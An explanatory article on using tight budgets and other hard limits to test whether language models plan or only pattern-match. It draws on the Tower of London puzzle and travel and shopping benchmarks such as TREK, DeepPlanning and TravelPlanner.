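# Hard resource limits as a test of whether language models plan

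## What do "planning", "pattern matching" and "hard limit" mean here?

A hard resource limit is a cap on money, time, memory, moves or some other quantity. An answer that exceeds it counts as wrong, however good it is otherwise. Several recent tests of language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, include such caps. For example, a model may have to plan a holiday on a fixed budget or write a program that finishes within a fixed time. In *DeepPlanning*, a set of travel and shopping tasks, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) write that optimising under limits on time and money "demands genuine planning ability". Whether it does depends on what planning is and how else a model could produce a good-looking plan.

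### A puzzle with a fixed number of moves

Psychologists used limits in this way long before language models existed. In *Specific impairments of planning*, the neuropsychologist Tim Shallice (1982) reported results from the Tower of London, a variation on the older Tower of Hanoi puzzle. Three coloured beads sit on three rods, which can hold three beads, two beads and one bead. The player moves one bead at a time, always from the top of a rod, until the arrangement matches a picture (Unterrainer and Owen, 2006, *Planning and problem solving*). In Shallice's original version, people had to match the picture in a specified number of moves (*Planning Following Stroke*).

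In a small example, a red bead sits on top of a blue one on the long rod, and a green bead sits on the middle rod. The target picture shows red alone on the long rod and blue on top of green. Red is already on the right rod, so moving it looks like a step backwards, but blue can't move until red does. One player moves red to the short rod, blue onto green, and red back to the long rod, which takes three moves. Another puts red on top of green, then has to move blue to the short rod, red back to the long rod, and blue onto green, which takes four. Both players reach the target, but under a limit of three moves only the first player would succeed, either by looking past the first move or by guessing well.

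Solvers do badly on the puzzle if they rely on what Unterrainer and Owen call "hill climbing", which means always taking the step that brings the present state closest to the goal. This often works, but it fails when the path to the goal goes through a state that looks worse.

Shallice found that people with damage towards the front of the left side of the brain needed more moves, and correcting for their spatial skill did not change the result. Owen and others later tested 26 people who had had surgery on the frontal lobes. These patients took about as long as healthy people before their first move, then much longer afterwards, and produced fewer perfect solutions. In another version, people had to work out the smallest number of moves in their heads and give that number as their answer, without touching the beads. On the harder problems, healthy volunteers thought for about twice as long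 in this version as healthy volunteers had in the earlier one. The patients' thinking time stayed close to normal, and their answers were often wrong. Unterrainer and Owen interpreted this as impulsiveness, meaning that the patients made a first move before they had a solution. Checking only whether the beads ended up in the right place would have missed much of this problem.

Some later versions enforce the limit literally. *The Importance of Socioeconomic Status as a Modulator of the Bilingual Advantage* describes a computer version in which a bar on the screen shows how many moves are left, and the problem ends when they run out.

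### Language models, reasoning models and agents

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a short word or part of one. The network reads the text so far and outputs a token, the software adds that token to the text, and this repeats until the network outputs a special token that marks the end (Kambhampati, Stechly and Valmeekam, 2025, *(How) Do Reasoning Models Reason?*). Developers first train the network to predict the next token across a huge amount of text, much of it from the web, and then train it further to be useful.

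A reasoning model writes out its working, which researchers call a "chain of thought", before it answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* compares it with an ordinary model using a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives up high until it is ground, and stays dry until it is drowned. The ordinary model answers "sugar cube" at once and then interprets each clue to fit. The reasoning model works through the clues, considers a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and settles on the coffee bean.

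In the best-known public recipe for training a model to write out its working, that of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, the model makes several attempts at a question whose answer a program can check. Training then makes the attempts that ended in a correct answer more likely. The score depends on the final answer, not the working. *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (2025) notes that this general kind of training can encourage a model to explore alternatives or even backtrack. But the model still generates the tokens of its working in the same loop as any others.

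An agent is a model connected to tools, such as a search engine or a booking database, that it uses over many steps. In DeepPlanning, the agent receives a traveller's request, looks up trains, hotels and opening hours with up to 400 tool calls, and then produces an itinerary. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) compares three ways of using a model on the same 1,040 planning questions. In one the model answers directly, in another it writes out its working, and in the third it runs as an agent that can keep notes in files while it searches.

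### Planning and pattern matching

Planning means choosing steps by working out their later consequences for a goal and its limits, and revising the choice when those consequences are bad. This is close to the usual view in cognitive science, which *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (2026) sums up as "reasoning about what to do". This definition doesn't address whether the system has a goal of its own.

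Kambhampati (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, divides planning into knowing the possible actions and standard recipes, and assembling that knowledge into a plan that works even though its parts compete for the same resources. For example, anyone who has read enough wedding plans can list a venue, a caterer and a band. That list can look complete even if nobody has checked whether the venue deposit leaves enough money for the caterer.

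Pattern matching means producing an answer because it resembles the answers to similar-looking problems, without working out its consequences in this one. People often use the term loosely, as an insult, but *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2025) defines it exactly. A learner may treat two fragments of input as interchangeable if they have appeared in the same surroundings at least *k* times and led to the same result every time. For example, a shopper who has seen two coupons give the same total on several baskets will expect the same on the next basket. The "coverage" of a set of examples is every input that the learner can reach from one of those examples by a chain of such swaps. Pattern matching is more than memorising, because it can correctly answer new questions within the coverage, but it has no basis for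 answering questions beyond it. When Chang and colleagues trained small GPT-2 networks from scratch on artificial tasks with 50 possible answers, accuracy outside the coverage stayed at about one in 50, which is chance.

Nobody can work out the coverage of a commercial model trained on much of the web. Researchers can instead change a problem and see what happens to the answer, because planning and pattern matching should lead to different results.

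Suppose we change only the names in a problem, so that "hotel" and "train" become meaningless strings. The result is a renamed problem, which researchers often call "obfuscated". A planner should do about as well as before, since every consequence is the same, but a pattern matcher should do worse, because the problem no longer resembles familiar ones. Now suppose one hotel's price goes up, so that the wording hardly changes but the trip no longer fits the budget. A planner has to find a different trip, perhaps by keeping the hotel and giving up a flight, while a pattern matcher will tend to produce much the same itinerary as before, since the request looks much the same.

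Planning and pattern matching are the ends of a range, and people don't fall neatly at either end. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, gave 142 people and 46 language models short questions about everyday events, each with two possible answers. People were right 71% of the time. They did well when soup was on the stove and someone turned the stove on, but when the soup was on the table instead, many failed to choose "colder". They also did better on questions about compass directions when the landmark was distant, such as a city (64%), than when it was nearby, such as a painting (58%), though the geometry is the same. Many of the models made mistakes on the same kinds of question. The strongest models beat the human average, but their answers matched people's less closely. Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that everyday reasoning in both people and models relies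 heavily on pattern matching. Each question needed only a single inference, so the results are little evidence of how anyone handles a budget. But since people also fail on changed problems, one such failure is weak evidence that a system can't plan at all.

### The dispute over what models do

The best-known sceptic is Subbarao Kambhampati, a planning researcher at Arizona State University. In 2024 he argued that language models perform "universal approximate retrieval", meaning that they rebuild likely continuations word by word from their training text, and the result can pass for a plan. Reasoning models arrived later that year and did much better on planning problems. Kambhampati and colleagues accepted the improvement and explained it as "iteratively compiling reasoning into retrieval". On this account, the real checking happens during training, when a program discards failed attempts,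 and the resulting model makes better first guesses. They added that "the jury is still out" on whether such models have moved beyond retrieval.

The opposing view is that training on reasoning has produced real search and checking in the model's working. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI holds this view with little qualification. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), he describes the model behind a famous mathematical proof of May 2026 as "reasoning like a human would", and attributes some widely reported failures to a training quirk in now-obsolete models.

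*Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) offers more careful support. It studies block-stacking puzzles and finds that the length of a model's working grows in proportion to the complexity of the plan, as we would expect if the working served as memory for a step-by-step search. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) starts from the hypothesis that a model gradually builds an internal representation of a problem's structure that no longer depends on the objects' names. If so, renaming the objects should matter less the longer a model works.

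Writing one token at a time does not rule out looking ahead, either. To write "an accountant", a model has to choose "an" before it writes the noun. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) finds internal signals for the coming noun in the Qwen-3 family of open models. The version with 14 billion parameters (the numbers that training sets) wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it, while the smallest versions always wrote "a". Looking one word ahead is much simpler than planning a week's itinerary.

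Both sides accept that the models achieve remarkable things, so solving another hard problem won't settle the dispute. Reading the steps a model writes out won't settle it either. Quanta Magazine reports a 2025 study of open reasoning models in which 30% to 60% of the written steps had very little effect on the answer. Kambhampati compares these steps to mumbling to oneself to jog the memory, and now places the models between pattern matching and reasoning, though closer to pattern matching. The remaining option is to change the problem and see what happens to the answer, and a limit is one of the easiest parts to change.

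### Kinds of limit

A prepaid card with 20 pounds on it sets a hard limit because the shop will decline any purchase above that amount. A friend's suggestion to spend "about 20 pounds" on a present sets a soft limit, since going over is a drawback but doesn't spoil the present. Programs also face hard limits on running time or memory, and sometimes on the instruction set, which is the complete list of basic operations a machine can carry out.

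A limit is binding if it rules out answers that would otherwise be acceptable. A 20-kilogram baggage allowance is binding for a traveller who wants to bring 25 kilograms, but not for one with a small rucksack. In the bead puzzle, a limit of three moves rules out the second player's solution, while a limit of four allows it. The budget ratio measures how tight a limit is. It is the allowed budget divided by the cost of the cheapest valid plan. If the cheapest trip that meets every request costs 1,000 dollars, a budget of 1,050 gives a ratio of 1.05, which is tight, and a budget of 1,500 gives 1.5, which is loose. If the ratio is below 1, the task is infeasible, meaning that no valid plan fits the budget, and the right response is to say so.

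Constraints also differ in how much of a plan they cover. A local constraint applies to one step or item, such as a hotel's star rating, while a global constraint applies to the whole plan, such as the total cost of a trip. Items that are each affordable can together exceed a budget. In DeepPlanning's shopping tasks, choosing the cheapest version of each item can fail, because a more expensive item may make a coupon usable and lower the total.

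Zhang and colleagues report case accuracy, the share of tasks in which every requirement is met. An itinerary scores zero unless it passes 21 checks of basic good sense and satisfies every personal request. Real trips are similarly strict, but a low case accuracy doesn't show which requirements were missed. Measuring the effect of a budget requires a paired test, which compares the same task with and without the limit, or with the limit at several levels, and changes nothing else. The argument that tight limits can distinguish planning from pattern matching depends on such comparisons.

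The last distinction is between the resources a model uses by thinking and those it uses by acting, much as someone organising a party has an evening to plan it and a sum of money to spend on it. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls these the internal and the external budget. For a model, the internal budget is mainly tokens. If the n turns of a task use c₁, c₂, …, cₙ tokens and the cap is B, then c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ must not exceed B, and a run that goes over is cut off and counts as a failure. The external budget can have several parts, each with its own cap. In *BAGEN*'s warehouse task, the agent has to manage dollars, weeks and storage space together, and these trade off against one another. More stock brings in more revenue but fills the warehouse, and borrowing helps now but has to be paid back later.

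A tight external budget requires a model to do more reasoning, while a tight internal budget, such as a token cap, limits how much reasoning it can do. A model that fails under a token cap may therefore be able to plan but have run out of tokens.

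## Why might a tight limit tell planning from pattern matching?

In an invented example, a traveller wants to spend two full days in another city. One flight costs 200 dollars but arrives at night, so the traveller needs three hotel nights at 90 dollars each, and the trip costs 470 dollars. Another flight costs 250 dollars but arrives in the morning, so the traveller needs only two hotel nights, and the trip costs 430 dollars.

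Much travel advice starts with finding the cheapest flight. Suppose a pattern matcher has learned to do the same, so it books the 200-dollar flight and then the hotel nights that go with it. The table compares it with a planner that works out the total cost of each trip before booking anything.

| Budget | Budget ratio | Takes the cheapest flight | Compares whole trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 645 | 1.5 | Passes at 470 | Passes with either trip |
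| 450 | 1.05 | Fails, 20 over budget | Passes at 430 |
| 380 | 0.88 | Fails, because it books the 470 trip anyway | Passes by saying that no trip fits |

The budget of 380 is too small for the trip because the cheaper flight arrives too late for the shorter hotel stay. Anyone who just adds up the lowest price for each part will miss this, since those two prices total exactly 380.

Many typical answers satisfy a loose limit, so passing is weak evidence of how a model found its answer. A tight limit leaves few valid answers, and reaching one often requires an early choice that looks worse on its own, such as the 250-dollar flight. A model can make that choice by working out the consequences, but will usually miss it if it relies on pattern matching.

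Some evidence suggests that loose limits hide differences between methods. *ZEBRA* (2026) compares its own methods of dividing a budget within a task with asking a language model to divide it. On 50 easy tasks, every method reached about 93% to 96% of the quality possible without a budget limit. When the budget for the same tasks was much tighter, one of the new methods did better than the language model. The paper concludes that "allocation quality matters only when the budget binds".

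*Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?* (2025) tested models on logic puzzles in which they had to find true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions. Most models did better on puzzles with more valid answers, but the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 was about equally accurate either way. (Difficulty doesn't rise steadily with tightness in these puzzles, which complicates the comparison with budgets.)

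### Choices that look good at the time

Even when a test has few valid answers, a model that only matches patterns might happen to produce one. The test therefore also needs a wrong option that such a model is likely to choose. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, call this a "myopic trap", an option that scores best at the current step but leads to a bad result later.

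In the trip example, the flight prices alone don't show which flight makes the whole trip cheaper, because that also depends on the price of the hotel. If the hotel costs *h* dollars a night, the trip costs 200 + 3*h* dollars with the night flight and 250 + 2*h* dollars with the morning flight, a difference of *h* − 50. At 90 dollars a night, choosing the cheaper night flight makes the trip 40 dollars more expensive. Below 50 dollars a night, the night flight is the right choice.

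Wang and colleagues prove a general version of this. If a rule chooses each step by a score for that step alone, and prefers one action to another somewhere, it's possible to construct a problem in which the rule gets no reward and the best plan gets as much as you like. Keeping several partial plans open, which is called beam search, doesn't solve this if the same scores decide which ones to keep. If ten night flights all cost less than 250 dollars and the solver keeps only the ten cheapest flights, it drops the morning flight before considering any hotels. But in some problems where every such rule fails, looking just one step ahead finds the best plan. For our traveller, that means adding the hotel bill to the price of each flight before choosing.

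Another experiment tested Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, on questions that required following several links through a database of facts. The model and the scoring stayed the same while the method of choosing steps varied. Choosing by immediate score, with or without beam search, often led into a trap at the first step. Looking ahead did so much less often. All the methods did equally well when the researchers forced a correct first step, and all of them failed when the researchers forced the trap, so most of the difference between the methods came from the first choice.

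This is good evidence that traps separate solvers that look ahead from solvers that don't, but weaker evidence about language models in general. Wang and colleagues treat ordinary written reasoning as a rule that scores one step at a time, but a model can look ahead in writing, for example by noting "this flight lands at night, so I'd need another hotel night" before it chooses a flight.

### How to set a tight budget

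Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TREK*, automatically find the cheapest trip for each of 800 requests. Agents search an invented database of 212,530 flights, hotels, attractions and rental cars in 375 cities. The data is invented partly to keep prices fixed, because the cheapest plan on a live booking site may be gone the next day.

For each request that has a solution, a program finds *C*, the cost of the cheapest plan that meets it, using the same prices that the scoring program uses later. It then multiplies *C* by a random number and rounds up to get the budget:

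- For a tight budget, the number is between 1.02 and 1.10.
- For a loose budget, it is between 1.35 and 1.80.

To set an infeasible budget, the program takes the least that any such trip could cost and multiplies it by a number between 0.55 and 0.92. The budget must also be below that minimum by at least 50 dollars or 5%, whichever is more.

For the trip above, where the cheapest plan and the floor are both 430 dollars, this gives tight budgets of 439 to 473 dollars, loose ones of 581 to 774, and infeasible ones of 236 to 380. The scoring program then checks every request again and drops any that is feasible when it should be infeasible, or the reverse. The final set has 267 tight requests, 266 loose ones and 89 that are infeasible because of the budget. Another 178 are infeasible for other reasons, such as a named hotel that doesn't exist. A refusal counts as correct only if it gives the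 right reason, and in the main score any overspending makes a plan fail.

The budget ratio is older than language models. Nakhost, Hoffmann and Müller (2012), in *Resource-Constrained Planning*, studied it for computer programs that plan deliveries with limited fuel or purchases with limited money. They also extended it to several resources at once, where it is the largest number by which we can divide every supply and still leave the task solvable.

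### How much a pass is worth

We can express the value of a test as a ratio:

value of a pass = (chance that a planner passes) ÷ (chance that a pattern matcher passes)

Statisticians call this a likelihood ratio. A ratio of 1 means a pass doesn't help distinguish a planner from a pattern matcher. The matching ratio for failures is the chance that a pattern matcher fails divided by the chance that a planner fails. All the percentages in this table are invented to show how the ratios work.

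| Version of the task | Planner passes | Pattern matcher passes | Value of a pass | Value of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 95% | 90% | 1.06 | 2.0 |
| Tight | 80% | 20% | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Tight, but familiar | 80% | 70% | 1.14 | 1.5 |
| Tight and very long | 8% | 2% | 4.0 | 1.07 |

If we start out thinking that a model is equally likely to be a planner or a pattern matcher, passing one tight task raises the chance that it is a planner to 80%. Passing one loose task instead raises it only to about 51%.

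The last row covers very hard tests. A pass on one is as strong evidence of planning as a pass on the ordinary tight task, but passes are rare. A low score can look like strong evidence against planning, but it is almost no evidence because nearly every model fails.

Multiplying the ratios over many tasks works only if the results are independent. Five independent passes at 4 to 1 give 1,024 to 1, but if all five trips come from one template, a model may pass them all through a single lucky habit.

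### How a planner can fail and a pattern matcher can pass

A tight limit makes a task harder in ways that have little to do with foresight. With a loose budget, a solver may be able to add up the cost of one reasonable trip and stop, while with a tight budget it may have to read about dozens of hotels and compare many totals. Suppose a solver gets 2% of its sums wrong, and the loose version takes four sums while the tight version takes 60. Its chance of getting every sum right falls from 92% (0.98⁴) to 30% (0.98⁶⁰), so its score would drop sharply even though it plans the same way both times.

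Real planning programs have trouble with tight limits too. Nakhost and colleagues found that the performance of many of them fell dramatically as the ratio approached 1. These programs search explicitly through sequences of actions, so they plan by any ordinary definition. But many of them estimate their distance from the goal with a shortcut that ignores fuel consumption, so the estimate doesn't account for running out.

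Arvand2, the researchers' own program, did best near a ratio of 1. It tries many random sequences of actions and treats each possible amount of fuel or money like any other fact about the world. So a system can get better at tight budgets by exploring more, without explicitly reasoning about the budget.

A problem that takes a search program a lot of work may not be especially hard for a language model. *Solver-Hard Is Not Model-Hard* (Verma, 2026) compared two families of logic problems with nearly the same number of conditions per variable. By one measure of search effort, one family was up to 51 times as hard for a standard solving program. Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Large 3 did worse on that family, by 20 and 17 percentage points, but Llama 4 Maverick did 32 points better on it. These are older open models, and no problem in either family had a solution, so the score counted only whether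 the models correctly said so. Still, it seems unsafe to assume that a lower budget ratio makes a task harder for every model.

Pattern matchers can also pass tight tests if they have seen something similar. Verma used the pigeonhole problem, a textbook case in which every pigeon needs its own hole but there is one more pigeon than there are holes, so no solution exists. Llama 3.3 gave the right answer on every standard version, and would have looked like an excellent reasoner if Verma had tested only those. When Verma renamed the variables and shuffled the order of the conditions, which leaves the logic unchanged, Llama 3.3's accuracy fell to 6.7%. Llama 4 Maverick got all the standard versions wrong, so its accuracy could not fall any further.

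A model trained on text that includes the trip in this section could also learn to answer "the morning flight" when a prompt contains the numbers 200, 250 and 90.

### What a good test needs

These problems suggest four controls: paired versions, infeasible cases, unfamiliar content and a check that the limit really binds.

The simplest pair gives the same trip with budgets of 645 and 450 dollars. A model that fails both may have trouble reading the request or writing its answer in the right format. A model that passes only the loose version has trouble with the limit, though it may just be making more arithmetic mistakes. To separate those mistakes from a habit of taking the cheapest flight, we can change the hotel price. At 30 dollars a night, the trip totals 290 with the night flight and 310 with the morning flight. With a budget of 305, the budget is again about 1.05 times the lowest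 total, and the model still has to compare two trips with sums of the same length, but now the cheapest flight is correct. A planner should do about equally well at both hotel prices, while a model that always takes the cheapest flight will pass only at 30 dollars. TREK lacks such pairs because each of its trips has only one budget, so a gap between its tight and loose scores could partly reflect differences between the trips.

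*EcoAgent-Bench* (Wu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea of opposite right answers to agents that pay for information. A simple search costs 18 units and a deep research tool costs 260. In some of the 304 tasks the simple search is enough, and in others the agent has to pay for more. To check the design, the researchers ran simple scripts that had access to the correct answers, so that only their spending decisions could go wrong. One script that always bought the expensive research passed 76.3% of all tasks, but only 12% in the group made up mostly of tasks where cheap evidence was enough. The researchers therefore also report the lower of a system's two group scores, because a system that always makes the same choice can still score well on average.

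They point out that their groups contain different questions, so a gap between the groups can't be attributed to the spending decision alone. Changing one hotel price avoids this problem, but this is easier with an invented trip than with questions from existing datasets.

The test needs both infeasible cases, to catch a model that always produces a plan, and feasible ones, to catch a model that always refuses. They work best in pairs whose limits are nearly the same. For example, if the cheapest valid trip costs 430 dollars, we could give the model a budget of 435 dollars in one case and 425 in the other, and award credit only if it books the trip in the first and says that nothing fits in the second.

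Zhang, Chen and Chen (2026), in *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs*, use this kind of scoring for logic problems. They pair each unsolvable problem with a solvable version made by one small edit, such as removing a condition. A model that always answers "solvable" is right half the time but never gets both problems in a pair right. A model that guesses at random gets a quarter of the pairs right. The strongest model they tested was GPT-5, from 2025. On problems with 25 or more variables, most of the models were right about half the time, but many got fewer than 20% of the pairs right.

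Close pairs also matter because some infeasible budgets are easy to spot. The cheapest flight and a single hotel night together cost more than a budget of 236 dollars, so a model can refuse without comparing trips.

Unfamiliar content, such as invented prices or arbitrary names, makes it harder to answer from memory. Qi and colleagues give an example of how strongly familiar content can influence a model. When planning a trip to Istanbul and Thessaloniki, Amazon's Nova Pro correctly booked hotels from the invented database, but then scheduled visits to Hagia Sophia and the White Tower, famous real landmarks that weren't in the database. Arbitrary names can also make a task harder to read, so a renamed tight version should be compared with a renamed loose version.

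The test also needs a check that the limit rules out the answer a model would otherwise give, because a low budget ratio doesn't guarantee this. TREK's method could give our trip a tight budget of 473 dollars, and then the 470-dollar trip would pass. With these prices, it would pass about one time in nine. One way to check is to run simple rules such as "take the cheapest flight" and confirm that they fail. Similarly, for tasks that require expensive research, Wu and colleagues keep a task only if a script limited to cheap searches fails it and one that buys the research succeeds. Another way is to ask the model for a trip with no budget, work out what its answer costs, and set the budget just below that.

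The check has to be repeated for each model, because models have different habits. One that always picks a morning arrival would pass at 450 dollars even if the budget played no part in its choice. Moving the limit can reveal this. Wu and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 budgets of 202, 370 and 644 units on 115 tasks where it needed the deep research tool and the whole route to the answer took about 322 units. The lowest budget was too small for the tool and the other two were large enough, but the model used it 0, 1 and 3 times. In the main test, it had used fewer units than the other two models with the same tools, but solved only 3.9% of the tasks. Wu and colleagues write that "budget compliance is not budget conditioning", meaning that a model can stay under a budget without using it to decide what to do.

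## Can models keep a trip or a purchase within budget?

TREK is the most direct published test of tight money budgets. The strongest model tested, GPT-5.6 from 2026, kept nearly all its trips within the limit, but fewer than half of its plans also met every other requirement. Scores on earlier tests were much lower, and some researchers have taken them as evidence that models can't plan a whole trip. To judge that claim, we need to know which requirements the models missed.

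### From 0.6% to 53% on TravelPlanner

Jian Xie and colleagues published TravelPlanner, a set of 1,225 trip requests, in 2024. For each request, an agent searches six databases and writes a multi-day itinerary that must make sense as a trip and meet the traveller's requirements, including a budget. The main score counts only plans that pass every check. Qi and colleagues report that an agent built on GPT-4-Turbo scored 0.6% in the first results.

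By March 2026 the score had risen to 52.65%. Bui, Li and Liu (2026) reached it in *HiMAP-Travel* by training Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to plan trips. One copy of the model divides the trip into days and suggests a budget for each, then other copies plan the days in parallel. A separate program tracks spending and rejects any booking that would take the total over the limit. If a day can't work, the copy planning it reports the shortfall and the first copy revises the outline.

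The spending record works like the prepaid card described earlier, and the program, not the model, keeps the running total. The system can't overspend, so its score mainly shows how often it can complete a good trip with the money it has. This is still an achievement, since the system has to find a cheaper hotel when an expensive one is blocked.

Bui and colleagues think models lose track of a budget because search results and notes pile up after the request that stated it. As evidence, they report that a system with the same model, training and tools scored about 44% when it planned the days in order. This fits their explanation, but the spending record and the revisions in their own system could also contribute to the difference in scores. They cite a score of 35% for ATLAS, a system that uses Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and checks plans after writing them. The large spread between systems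 suggests that TravelPlanner scores depend heavily on the software and training around a model.

### DeepPlanning's trips and shopping carts

Zhang and colleagues from Alibaba's Qwen team published DeepPlanning in January 2026. It has 120 travel tasks, each in Chinese and English, and 120 shopping tasks in English. Each travel task has nine search tools and its own database of about 7,700 records. Each shopping task has 15 tools and about 170 records.

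The researchers build each task around a solution. For a trip, they start with a departure city, a destination and a date, then add personal requests, such as a flight after 7:00. Next they add obstacles that the agent can discover only by searching, such as an attraction that is closed on the planned day. They adjust the database until exactly one best solution remains. A language model then rewrites the requirements as a natural-sounding request, and human experts review it.

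A language model converts each trip itinerary into a fixed format, and a program checks it. For shopping tasks, the program compares the products in the cart with those in the best cart, and the model being tested fails the task if any product is wrong.

Coupons make the best cart hard to find. One coupon in the instructions takes 200 yuan off every 1,200 yuan spent. Suppose the cheapest versions of all the items add up to 1,180 yuan, which is too little to use it. Exchanging one item for a version that costs 30 yuan more raises the total to 1,210 yuan, and the coupon then lowers the final price to 1,010. Since only the cheapest suitable cart counts, the task is about as strict as a budget ratio of exactly 1.

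GPT-5.2, at its highest reasoning setting, had the highest share of fully correct trips, at 35.0%. But it averaged 88.5% on the eight groups of commonsense checks and met all the personal requests in 83.3% of the tasks. The table shows how much written reasoning, or "thinking", added to the share of fully correct answers. All four models date from 2025.

| Model | Trips, without thinking | Trips, with thinking | Shopping, without thinking | Shopping, with thinking |
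|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.4% | 35.0% | 8.6% | 54.2% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 6.7% | 22.7% | 45.8% | 45.0% |
| Qwen3-Max | 0.8% | 13.8% | 24.7% | 43.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.0% | 0.7% | 10.6% | 42.5% |

Thinking helped most of these models a lot, as we would expect if written reasoning lets a model work out the consequences of a choice before committing to it. It may also just reduce arithmetic errors and skipped checks. Claude 4.5 Opus gained nothing from thinking in the shopping tasks, possibly because the cart keeps its own total and checks whether a coupon applies. In the travel tasks, the model has to add up the prices itself.

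GPT-5.2 also made about 224 tool calls per trip, compared with about 73 for Claude 4.5 Opus with thinking. It took nearly ten times as many turns as its predecessor, GPT-5.1, which bundled many searches into each turn. A tight cap on turns could therefore have changed the ranking.

### Does the gap show a failure of global planning?

Zhang and colleagues point out that GPT-5.2 scores high on separate requirements but 35.0% on whole trips. They conclude that models struggle to combine correct individual actions into a coherent plan. But all-or-nothing scoring can produce a gap this large even if combining the parts adds no difficulty.

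Suppose GPT-5.2 passes each of the eight groups of commonsense checks 88.5% of the time and meets the personal requests 83.3% of the time. If these nine results are independent, the chance of passing all of them is

0.885⁸ × 0.833 ≈ 0.31, or 31%.

This is slightly below GPT-5.2's actual score of 35.0%. Zhang and colleagues don't make this calculation, but the scores they report are enough to make it for other models too. All the models in the next table used thinking.

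| Model | Commonsense score | Personal requests met | Predicted fully correct | Actually fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 88.5% | 83.3% | 31% | 35.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 79.3% | 70.9% | 11% | 22.7% |
| GPT-5 | 78.7% | 65.9% | 10% | 18.9% |
| Qwen3-Max | 64.0% | 61.7% | 2% | 13.8% |

Every model did better than predicted. The eight groups probably aren't equally hard, but allowing for that would only lower the predictions, because a product of numbers with a fixed average is largest when they are all equal. The models probably beat the predictions because failures cluster, with a difficult trip failing several checks at once and an easy one passing them all. Scores did fall as trips grew from two days to seven.

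So the gap isn't evidence that the models have a separate problem putting the parts together. It also doesn't show that they handle global constraints well, because some of the checks are themselves global, such as whether the plan's costs add up correctly.

The errors themselves are better evidence. Zhang and colleagues examined 140 failed runs by Claude 4.5 Opus with thinking, 80 of them trips and 60 of them shopping tasks. The most common category was what they call global optimisation, with 101 errors in the trips and 52 in the shopping. (One run can contain several errors.)

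The "global" category is broader than its name suggests. In the trips, it includes visiting the same type of restaurant too often, scheduling two activities at the same time, and starting a day somewhere other than where the last one ended. A model can find an overlap just by comparing one activity with the next, but no single pair of bookings reveals overspending. The published counts don't show how many of the 101 errors involved money.

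Other errors were clearly local. The trip plans had 86 errors that conflicted with common sense or the situation, such as booking a flight for four people when only two seats were left. Sometimes the model found the right fact but copied it wrongly, for example by writing 150 yuan for something that cost 100. An error like this can put the total over budget even if the bookings were well chosen.

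The shopping errors are stronger evidence of trouble with global constraints, because that error category includes failures to find the best combination of products and coupons. Accuracy also fell when tasks added price ranges, and fell again when they added coupons. But the harder levels contain different tasks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the added constraints. A model can also miss the best cart because it overlooked a product, even if it correctly compared the carts it considered.

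### Tight, loose and impossible budgets

TREK comes closer to testing the limit itself because its requests have tight, loose or impossible budgets. Qi and colleagues tested 15 models, each with at most 15 paid tool calls per request. The table shows five of the models, and its two middle columns give the share of requests that failed each check.

| Model | Solvable trips fully correct | Failed the budget check | Failed the check on the traveller's needs | Impossible requests correctly refused |
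|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 46.2% | 5.3% | 53.7% | 97.0% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 17.1% | 8.3% | 73.1% | 93.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.9% | 8.6% | 77.3% | 91.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.4% | 45.0% | 91.2% | 61.8% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.4% | 56.7% | 91.2% | 23.2% |

A low share of fully correct trips is weak evidence that a model overspends. DeepSeek-V3.2 passed the budget check on more than nine requests in ten but got fewer than one trip in twenty fully right. It failed the check for enough travel time between events on 85.4% of the requests.

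The published scores combine tight and loose budgets, but the totals still put bounds on each model's results for each type. GPT-5.6 failed the budget check on 28 of the 533 solvable requests (5.3%). Even if all 28 had tight budgets, it passed on 239 of the 267 tight ones, or about 90%. Qwen3-Next-80B failed on 302 requests. Only 267 budgets were tight, so at least 35 of its failures were on loose ones.

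GPT-5.6 may have overspent even less often than this suggests. The scores imply that it wrongly treated about 27 solvable requests as impossible, and it failed several unrelated checks on almost exactly the same number of requests. That would happen if a refusal fails every check. If so, nearly all its budget failures were refusals rather than plans that cost too much. GPT-5.6 may have failed to find a trip within budget and concluded that none existed, but the scores don't show what reasons it gave.

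It also gave the right reason for refusing 259 of the 267 requests for which no trip was possible. Of the 267, 89 had impossible budgets, so even if all eight mistakes were among those, it got 81 of them right, or 91%. Some of the impossible budgets were easy to spot, which makes this result less impressive, but Qwen3-Next-80B correctly refused only 23.2% of impossible requests of all kinds.

These results show that GPT-5.6 stays within tight budgets, but not that it can find a complete trip within one. It got 246 solvable trips fully right, and 266 of the solvable requests had loose budgets, so every fully correct trip could have had a loose budget. That is unlikely, but ruling it out would take separate scores for tight and loose budgets.

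A TREK request can also name a type of traveller, such as "elderly travelers" or "with children", and the agent has to work out what they need. For example, an older traveller's hotel should have a lift, grab bars or another feature from a list, and one listed feature is usually enough to pass. Missing these needs was GPT-5.6's most common failure by far. The failure is mostly local, because the agent can check each hotel on its own. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the lists themselves, so some bookings counted as failures may be reasonable hotels that lack a listed feature.

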